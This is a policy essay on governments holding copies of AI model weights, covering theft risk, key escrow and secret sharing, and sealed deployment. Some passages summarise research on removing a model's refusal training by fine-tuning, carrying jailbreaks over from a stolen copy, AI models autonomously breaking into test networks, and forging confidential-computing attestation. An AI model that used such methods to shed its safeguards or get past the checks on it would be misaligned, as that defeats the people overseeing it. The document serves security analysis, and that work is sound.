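Stolen hacking tools are in several ways a closer precedent for model weights than escrowed keys are. The NSA and CIA stored such tools and lost some, whereas no theft of escrowed keys is known. Agencies must also keep both tools and weights ready for staff to use, and a thief can use either without first recording messages to decrypt.

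Stolen hacking tools can harm people who have never dealt with the agency, such as patients in an English hospital. A stolen model that is good at hacking could do the same. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the agency may not notice the theft.

The comparison has limits. The agencies had developed many of these tools in secret, so others could get them mainly by stealing them from the government. A thief could instead steal an AI model's weights from its developer. EternalBlue was also a small program that ran on ordinary computers, while a large model needs expensive processors. And hackers have to send their tools into other people's networks, where someone may capture them, whereas an agency can use a model without letting the file leave the building.

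Both thefts also became famous because something went badly wrong. Two known losses at two agencies over the twenty years to 2026 would work out at 5% per agency per year, which is coincidentally the same as the invented figure for *g*. Counting thirty years would give 3.3%, and neither figure includes thefts that nobody discovered or the many secrets that stayed safe.

Even so, the tools are better evidence about custody than the keys are. Their loss shows that agencies with strong reasons and plenty of money to protect a digital secret can still lose it, though it doesn't show that an agency is more likely to lose a model than the model's developer is.

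### AI models as burglars

The risk to both copies may be rising, because AI models are getting better at breaking into networks. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

An unnamed US official later gave a more limited account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run a test in which Mythos identified some weaknesses in highly secure systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

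The difference between the two accounts is important because finding a weakness is only the first step in breaking into a system. Neither account describes what access Mythos had at the start. If the testers connected it directly to a classified network, a foreign spy would first have to get into that network. Even the official's version suggests that these systems had weaknesses their owners hadn't found, and the agencies could at least repair them after the test.

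AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British test in December in which the models attacked a simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its design. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator in the research section.

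Two OpenAI models cracked AISI's hardened cyber range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a smaller, weakly defended network.

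The test was easier for the models than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one of Windows' password protections was off. A badly configured router let the models appear to be inside the network. They also didn't have to copy a terabyte of data and get it out unnoticed.

AISI pointed out that few real companies have a network like this one, which ran entirely on local machines. A classified network is more likely to run that way. But an outside attacker would have more trouble connecting to one, and would probably face human defenders once inside.

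AI models that are better at hacking make theft more likely from developers as well as governments. If both yearly risks in the first example doubled, to 20% and 10%, the total would rise from 14.5% to 28%. The government's copy would then add 8 percentage points instead of 4.5. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, so the risks won't necessarily keep rising.

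### Are classified facilities still safer?

Weights are probably safer on a classified network than on a developer's machines, at least against outsiders. A developer that sells a model over the internet has to keep working copies of the weights on machines that customers can reach indirectly. RAND thought in 2024 that standard products and practices couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A classified network has far fewer users and no direct connection to the internet. CSIS notes that such networks are not immune to attack, but an attacker has to find an insider, a contaminated device or some other way into the network.

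The people working there are also vetted more strictly. Governments can question applicants' relatives and associates, search official records and prosecute anyone who leaks a classified file. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting for AI companies, which they describe as the closest private substitute for government clearances. They doubt this would be enough and suggest that companies may need government help.

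The proposed standards for AI companies borrow heavily from government practice. RAND's SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on the ones for American intelligence facilities. Those rules include shielding against stray radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing, and double-door entrances that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Many government sites already have these protections, but most developers would have to build them.

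But a facility that meets these rules doesn't automatically reach SL5. RAND counts top-secret protection as one of many requirements, along with eight independent layers of security. The CIA's tools were on a classified network when Schulte took them. A model can also reach a government building before full protections are in place, as may have happened at Los Alamos.

A very secure government copy would add little to today's risk. If the risk of theft were 10% at the developer and 1% at the agency, the total would be 10.9%, so improving the developer's security would reduce the risk far more than removing the government's copy. But if developers cut their own risk to 1%, the same government copy would nearly double the total, to about 2%.

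## What is lost when weights leak, compared with a master key?

A spy who steals an escrow agent's master key can read the recorded messages of everyone who relied on that agent. Stealing a model's weights instead gives the spy a program that can write software, answer scientific questions or look for ways into a network, with no developer watching how it is used. The weights don't let the spy read anyone's messages, and they don't contain users' conversations with the model unless the developer trained the model on them.

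| | Stolen master key | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does the thief gain? | Users' encrypted messages, old and new | A capable model that the developer can't monitor |
| What else does the thief need? | Recordings of the messages | Processors to run the model |
| Who is harmed? | Everyone whose messages the thief can record | The developer, and whoever the thief uses the model against |
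| Can the custodian reverse the loss? | Only for future messages, by changing the key | No |
| What changes with time? | Old messages stay readable | The model still works, but better ones overtake it |

### What the custodian can undo

An escrow agent that discovers a theft can switch to a new key, which protects messages sent from then on. But the switch may be slow. Clipper's unit keys, for example, were inside the chips, so a user whose key leaked would presumably have needed a new chip.

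A developer has no such remedy. It can train a new model, but the stolen one will keep working. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible". The Chinese company Z.ai admitted that it couldn't control its GLM-5.3 model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer couldn't control a stolen model either, unless the police found every copy. Discovering the theft would still help, because the developer could warn likely targets.

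For weights, the nearest equivalent of forward secrecy would be to delete old models so they can't be stolen later, but those are the models least worth stealing. A thief wants the newest model, whose weights have to exist for as long as anyone uses it. Ana's phone can also encrypt each of her 21,900 messages with its own key, so that one stolen key opens only one message. A model's abilities can't be divided that way, because whoever has the file has all of them.

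### Misuse without the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing. In 2025 OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. OpenAI then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing might.

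Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's o3 on the company's own tests, though it roughly equalled o3 on a set of outside biology tests. Wallace and colleagues hadn't expected dramatic gains, because gpt-oss was already extensively trained. OpenAI had an interest in reassuring results, since it used them to support its decision to publish the weights. If the results hold more widely, a thief who removes the safeguards mostly gets abilities the model already had. The danger then depends on how capable the model was when stolen, and governments now want models far more capable than gpt-oss.

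Nobody has shown that a developer can build safeguards that survive this kind of tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for a model hundreds of times larger, but it gives developers no reason to rely on safeguards inside the weights.

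Removing safeguards can also be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Safeguards can also be removed without theft, because some developers let paying customers train a closed model further without seeing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who used OpenAI's service to compromise a model's safeguards for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect what customers send and close their accounts, and it has no such control over a thief with a private copy.

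The weights of GLM-5.3 are public, so researchers can test what an attacker could do with them and who might be harmed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each in computing. It used fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker could have stolen users' saved passwords as soon as they loaded a web page carrying the attack. This was a controlled test and no one was attacked, but any of Firefox's roughly 200 million users could have been a victim.

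In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's own safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledged that the model could help people defend their systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face used an earlier version, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models prevented those models from helping.

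That benefit comes from open publication, so defenders get nothing if a spy agency steals a model and keeps the weights to itself. If the thief posts the weights online, defenders can use them, but so can every criminal with enough computing power.

### Practising on a stolen copy

A stolen model can also help someone attack the version still in use. An attacker who tries thousands of ways to trick a model on the developer's service may be noticed and lose the account. The developer can't see attempts on a private copy, and a trick that works on the copy may work on the original.

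Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied how often jailbreaks carry over from one model to another. They gave 20 open models 10,329 prompts designed to defeat refusals, collected ten answers to each, and compared every pair of models. A prompt that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented ordinary, harmless requests in similar ways internally. They found no pair of very similar models where jailbreaks carried over poorly. A stolen copy is identical to the original, so jailbreaks should carry over even better, though the study didn't test that case.

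Attackers can get part of this advantage without stealing anything. Angell and colleagues also trained three models to imitate three others, using only the others' answers to harmless requests, which any customer could collect. After this training, prompts that defeated the imitations worked better on the originals than before.

A speech recognition experiment gives one estimate of how much attackers gain from having a program's real weights rather than an imitation. Attackers can alter a recording slightly so that a program transcribes the wrong words. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), attacks that used the target program's own weights caused about 55 to 61 errors per 100 words. Attacks that used the closest available imitation, which was trained on the same data, caused 8 or 9 fewer, so most of the effect did not require the real weights. But outsiders rarely have a developer's training data,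 so their imitations would probably work less well, and chatbots may behave differently from speech recognition programs.

A trick that works on a stolen copy could still fail against the developer's service, which may have separate programs that screen requests and answers. The developer can also retrain or replace the version its customers use, so this harm is partly reversible even though the theft is not. Until the developer acts, however, one weakness could affect everyone who uses the model, which makes this harm closer to the loss of a master key than ordinary misuse is.

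### What a model remembers

A model's weights sometimes contain parts of its training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the chance that it would reproduce the text that came next, about a paragraph, word for word. They counted a passage as memorised if that chance was at least one in a thousand.

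Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

This would matter much more if an agency had trained its copy on classified documents, because a thief might then recover some of them. No public experiment shows how likely that is. A secret report might appear only once in the training data, while a famous novel probably appears many times, in whole or in quotations. Cooper and colleagues also started from the real text of each book, which a thief wouldn't have for a secret report. But an agency might train its model repeatedly on a small collection of documents, which would make memorisation more likely, and a thief with the weights could make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing.

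Documents recovered from leaked weights would be the same kind of loss as decrypted messages. They would expose past information, and changing the model afterwards wouldn't make it secret again. Revealing an informant's name, for example, could still be dangerous ten years later. But this would harm the government and the people named in its files, not the general public. An agency can avoid this loss by not training the model on secrets. Its staff could still type secrets into the model every day, because using a model doesn't change its weights. The records of their questions are separate files, which also need protection.

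### How long a thief stays ahead

A stolen model is most dangerous while nobody can get an equally good one legally. Open models have been catching up with the best closed models within months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can handle.

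The latest general comparison gives a shorter delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

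The delay is longer for hacking. AISI measured it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result for GLM-5.3 in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap had broadly held.

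Defenders can use these months to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A thief who steals a model at its release takes that time away. The thief's lead could be longer than the published figures, which all count from the day a closed model became public. Someone who stole a model from an agency on the first day of the White House framework's 30-day preview could gain another month.

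The need for expensive processors would still stop most individual criminals, though not a foreign state. Kimi K3.1 Pro is as large as Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. But the cost of a single attack wouldn't deter anyone who already had the processors. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 per attempt at the advertised price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. Once an open model has caught up, it may also be cheaper for a thief to run than the stolen one.

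Imitation also reduces the value of stolen weights, because a rival can train its own model on a closed model's answers and acquire some of its abilities without the weights. The better this works, the less a thief gains by taking them. Experiments by Angell and colleagues show that such training makes the two models more alike internally, but they don't show how much ability passes from one to the other.

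Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that trains its own models could keep using a stolen technique long after the stolen model is out of date.

### One model, stolen twice

Suppose a thief had stolen Claude Opus 4.5 when Anthropic released it in November 2025. No open model could match it at hacking then. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V4-Pro, which did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks. In June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in the longer simulated attack. The thief would have been five to seven months ahead of everyone who relied on open models.

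If the theft had happened in November 2026 instead, the thief would have gained no new ability to hack, because anyone had been able to download an equally good model for about five months, and better ones had come out since. The thief might still have learned something about Anthropic's techniques, or found tricks that worked on customers who hadn't moved to a newer model.

The same delay makes the theft of an escrowed key worse. If Ana had sent Ben 21,900 messages by November 2025 and kept sending 20 a day, the thief would get another 7,300 during a year's delay.

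| | Stolen in November 2025 | Stolen in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5: lead over open models in short hacking tasks | About 5 months | None |
| Opus 4.5: lead over open models in longer attacks | Almost 7 months | None |
| Agent's key: Ana's messages that the thief can read | 21,900 | 29,200 |

The copy of o3 that reached Los Alamos in May 2025 has lost value in the same way. o3 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points this year, so the best open models are probably well ahead of o3. If someone stole the Los Alamos copy today, the main worry would be anything the laboratory had added to it. No public account says whether the laboratory has trained it on classified material.

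A copied model becomes less valuable to a thief as it ages, but an agency that receives every new model always has one worth stealing. The decline in value also depends on companies continuing to publish strong open models, because a stolen closed model would keep its lead for longer if the strongest open ones disappeared. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and according to Mozilla, Washington has since debated a ban and decided against it.

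A model's abilities also don't become harmless when others acquire them. Companies can repair the software flaws that an old model finds, but a population can't protect itself from a new disease nearly as fast. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, the release of an equally capable open model would make the theft matter less, but the danger would remain. AISI warns that its measurements cover only hacking, so a stolen model's lead might be longer or shorter in biology.

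### Is it everyone's security?

For a stolen master key, "everyone's security" is close to literally true, even if the thief never gets round to reading Ana's messages.

When weights leak, Ana loses nothing until someone uses the model against her or something she depends on. People can already do that with free models that are a few months behind, so the leak adds to a risk she shares with others, and it adds most just after a new model appears. If she uses the same model herself, she also faces the risk that attackers have practised on a copy of it.

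For most leaks, then, "public safety" describes what is at risk better than "everyone's security," which suggests that everyone loses something at the moment of the theft. "Public safety" covers harm that could happen to anyone but will probably happen to only some people, such as the customers of one bank or the patients of one hospital. It also covers the worst case, in which a stolen model helps someone start an epidemic. Because a master key can expose people's secrets but can't make them ill, a leak like that could do far more damage than a master key could.

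## Could a government copy be held more safely than an escrowed key?

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that police demands for near-instant access ruled out "the full range of safeguards" that a company can use for its own keys. A company can keep spare keys offline or share them among several employees. It can also tell the owner about each request, take time to check the request, and keep records for an auditor.

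A copy of model weights can have more or fewer of these safeguards depending on what the government wants it for. A sealed deposit can have all of them. An agency that uses a model every day has to give up offline storage and delay, but it can still keep detailed logs, share them with the developer, and require two people to be present whenever someone opens the cabinet.

### A deposit that nobody uses

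A sealed deposit would need only ordinary technology. It could work like this:

1. The developer generates a random 256-bit key and uses it to encrypt the weights with AES, the standard cipher for stored files.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the encrypted file, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file.
3. It copies the file to disks, which a custodian locks in a vault with no network connection.
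4. It splits the key into shares, gives each share to a different holder and destroys the whole key. The developer keeps its own working weights, so it doesn't need this key.
5. All the parties sign an agreement that names the event that opens the deposit, who confirms it, and how long the developer has to object.
6. If the event happens, the holders bring their shares to an offline computer, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file.

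The developer splits the key rather than the weights because, as Abelson and colleagues noted, the best splitting methods produce parts that are each as large as the whole secret. Three shares of a 256-bit key take up about 96 bytes, while three shares of weights the size of Kimi K3's would take up 4.7 terabytes.

The custodian can't tell from an encrypted file whether it contains the right model. A developer might deposit an old version by mistake or random numbers on purpose. Both sides could check by decrypting the deposit once on an offline computer, asking the model test questions and then wiping the machine, though this would briefly expose the weights.

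### How to split a key

In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method for splitting a secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, say 4, and draws the line 7 + 4*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. For *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 11, 15 and 19, which become 0, 4 and 8. The shares are therefore (1, 0), (2, 4) and (3, 8).

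The secret is the value of the line when *x* is 0. Two holders with (1, 0) and (2, 4) know that the line rises by 4 at each step, so they subtract 4 from its value at *x* = 1 and get −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The other two pairs of holders get the same answer. Someone with only (2, 4) learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line also passes through that point. A real key needs a much larger prime number in place of 11, and a rule that requires three holders uses a curve instead of a line.

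Clipper's split key needed both halves, so losing one would have made the key useless. A two-of-three split can still be used if one holder's share is lost in a fire or one holder refuses to cooperate. But the choice of holders matters at least as much as the mathematics. Two agencies under the same president could open the deposit without anyone else's agreement, whereas an agency that shares the key with the developer and a court would need one of them to agree.

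Splitting also makes theft harder, though less than it first appears, because a thief can collect shares over many years. Suppose the encrypted file and each share all have a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and the thefts are independent. After ten years, the chance that one thief could have collected the file and two shares is about 14%, compared with a 40% chance that a single readable copy would have been stolen.

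The holders can reduce that risk by replacing their shares every year. They keep the secret 7 but choose a new line, such as 7 + 9*x*, which gives (1, 5), (2, 3) and (3, 1). A thief who combines the old share (1, 0) with the new share (2, 3) gets 8 instead of 7. The thief therefore has to steal two shares in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 3%. These percentages are invented, but the advantage of replacing shares doesn't depend on them.

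### Escrow that both sides want

A sealed deposit is a form of key escrow, since other people keep a secret for years so that someone can open the developer's file. It therefore raises some of the same concerns. Abelson and colleagues warned that an agent might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor while it could still decrypt. A two-of-three split makes this easier to manage, because the remaining holders can issue new shares and exclude the one that failed.

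The conditions are much better than the ones the police wanted, though, because the developer takes part in any decision to open the deposit and the holders might never have to use the key. When the model is out of date, the holders can destroy their shares of the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted file useless, including stolen ones.

Businesses already have a similar arrangement for software, called source-code escrow. A hospital that relies on a program from a small supplier may worry that the supplier will go bankrupt and nobody will be able to repair the program. The supplier can leave the source code, the version programmers read and edit, with an independent agent. Under their contract, the agent may give the code to the hospital in set circumstances, typically if the supplier closes or stops maintaining the program. This protects the hospital and helps the supplier sell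 to customers who might otherwise have refused to buy.

A deposit of weights would resemble source-code escrow only if the developer could decline it and the government couldn't change the terms later. If a law made deposits compulsory and let officials decide when to open them, the developer's consent would no longer be a safeguard.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nearest published design, "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer's researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside an authorised environment until an oversight body grants a key. This gives the oversight body a veto over the model's release instead of a copy of the weights.

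### Could a thief wait for better codebreaking?

Someone who steals the encrypted disks without the key could keep them until codebreaking improves. Re-encrypting the vault's copy wouldn't help, because the thief would still have the old version.

AES itself looks safe. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by its Mythos model, on AES with a 128-bit key, weakened to 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. With a 256-bit key, AES uses 14 rounds. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, called the attack no threat to AES and thought it perhaps more significant that Mythos had found nothing stronger. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, explains that ciphers like AES have "a high ratio of muddle to mathematics", which leaves little structure for a new discovery to exploit.

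Public-key encryption has much more structure, and a developer might use it to send the shares over a network. On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't say which methods were affected.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He based this on a list of methods that the NSA wants its contractors to look for. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, since the NSA had already recommended the same alternatives. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reported that the security writer Bruce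 Schneier said a reliable source had told him one of the curves, P-256, was broken. Valsorda's reading seems more likely, but nobody who knows the details has confirmed it publicly.

The newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are more secure. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on their underlying mathematics, but it would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in the standards.

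A sealed deposit can mostly avoid the problem if people carry the shares by hand. If the developer sent them over a connection protected by one of the suspect curves, a spy who recorded the traffic might later read all three, and by then it would be too late to replace them.

The deposit also doesn't have to stay secret for long. Bellovin, who co-wrote the 1997 report, points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Most models' weights lose their value to a thief much sooner, unless the model could help someone make a biological weapon or its developer trained it on classified documents.

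### Sealing a model that is running

Almost none of this protects a model in use, because its weights must stay readable in memory. A popular model also runs on many machines. Jain and colleagues note that companies run models on rented processors and in data centres spread over several regions, and that the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. A thief therefore has many places to look for the weights and plenty of time to find them.

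Developers can partly close this gap with confidential computing, which runs the model in protected hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes processors with secret keys built in at the factory. The processor encrypts data before sending it to separate memory chips and decrypts it only when it comes back, so a technician who taps the wires sees scrambled data. But engineers find it harder to debug and train a model they can't inspect.

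According to Asad and Grunseid, the machine proves that its protection is on with two reports, one from the main processor and one from the graphics processors. If someone can forge this proof, the developer may give the key to the weights to a machine with no protection.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed how to do this for less than $1,000. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron to build a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values. By matching these repeats, they worked out a secret key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine, which let them sign false reports for an unprotected machine. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, and ran work on unprotected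 graphics processors while passing both the Intel and Nvidia checks.

Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their protection, and expect customers to trust whoever runs the building.

Researchers announced two more attacks in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board that makes a server's memory ignore new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Someone can install the board in minutes, and it is harder to notice than earlier devices because it runs at the memory's full speed. On Intel machines, the researchers also used it to forge the proof of protection. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no added hardware. Whoever controls an AMD server's management software can misdirect the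 messages that set up the server's memory protection, then read the protected memory or forge the proof.

A third weakness is the connection to the machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar, of TU Dresden, led research showing that an attacker can let a customer check a genuine protected server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the server's proof to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Intel's reports also use signatures based on the P-256 elliptic curve, so if that curve is broken, someone might forge a report without physical access to the machine.

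### What is left to the people on site

The developer can make these attacks harder by supplying the machine and bringing the key in person. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving only particular processors in places known to be secure. This would stop an agency, or a thief on its staff, from presenting a different machine, but it wouldn't stop someone from tapping the approved one. To prevent tapping, the developer would need locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals in a building where the agency controls the guards.

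A seal is therefore most useful against one dishonest employee who has to hide the work from colleagues. It protects much less against the agency itself, which can give its best engineers a spare machine and as much time as they need. That may be acceptable if the developer mainly fears theft by a foreign spy, since the agency fears that too. A developer that wants to be sure the agency never copies the weights would have to rely mostly on the contract and the law.

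Authorised users can also do harm without seeing the weights, by asking the model for something they shouldn't. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes protected hardware that runs a model only if at least two of three governing bodies approve the use. This would apply the idea of a two-of-three key to a running model, but the rule would be only as reliable as the hardware enforcing it. Approving every question would also be far too slow for an office of analysts, so the bodies would probably have to approve whole projects.

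### Testing without a copy

Officials can often test a new model at the developer's premises or remotely, but their test questions may also be secret. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might reveal what the government knows about such weapons.

Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) tried a solution with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how they put an Anthropic model and the institute's biology questions together in protected hardware, so that Anthropic couldn't read the questions and the institute couldn't read the weights. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. Once everything was installed, the test took less than two hours. The organisers had not yet scaled the method up to the largest models.

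The attacks on protected hardware also apply here, so the machine's location matters. The government's questions are at greater risk if the machine is in the developer's building, and the weights are at greater risk if it is in a government building. The two sides could choose the location based on which secret would do more damage if stolen, or they could use a site that neither controls.

Some tests involve altering the model, for example by training it to be as good as possible at hacking. The developer can do that training for the government and let officials test the result. The disadvantage is that officials have to trust the developer to try hard, but they could ask to watch the work or specify the training data.

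### Which arrangement suits which purpose?

| What the government wants | Suitable arrangement | Speed | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To test a new model | A visit to the developer, or hosted access | Days to arrange | Little, since the developer can refuse |
| To use a model for ordinary work | Hosted access | Immediate, with the newest version | Little, since the developer can cut it off |
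| To use a model with classified data | Sealed deployment | Slow to install and update | Some, since the model keeps running on an isolated network |
| To keep a service going if a developer fails | Sealed deposit | Days or weeks to open | None until the deposit opens, then a great deal |
| To retrain a model alone, or keep it after a refusal | Working copy | Immediate once installed | Almost complete, apart from new versions |

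Only the last purpose needs a working copy, which has the fewest safeguards of the four arrangements.

Weights alone wouldn't be enough to provide continuity of service. A useful deposit would also include the supporting software and instructions, and the government would need enough processors and people who know how to run the model. It would have to replace the deposit whenever the developer released a new version. A deposit may also be less necessary if the developer goes bankrupt, because the weights would be among its most valuable property and another company would probably buy them and continue the service. A deposit would help most if that sale took months or if the only buyer was one the government wouldn't accept.

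An agency that wants independence can also download an open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and run it on an isolated classified network without negotiating a contract or usage policy, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. The model would usually be some months behind the best closed ones, but the agency could alter it freely and keep it for as long as it liked.
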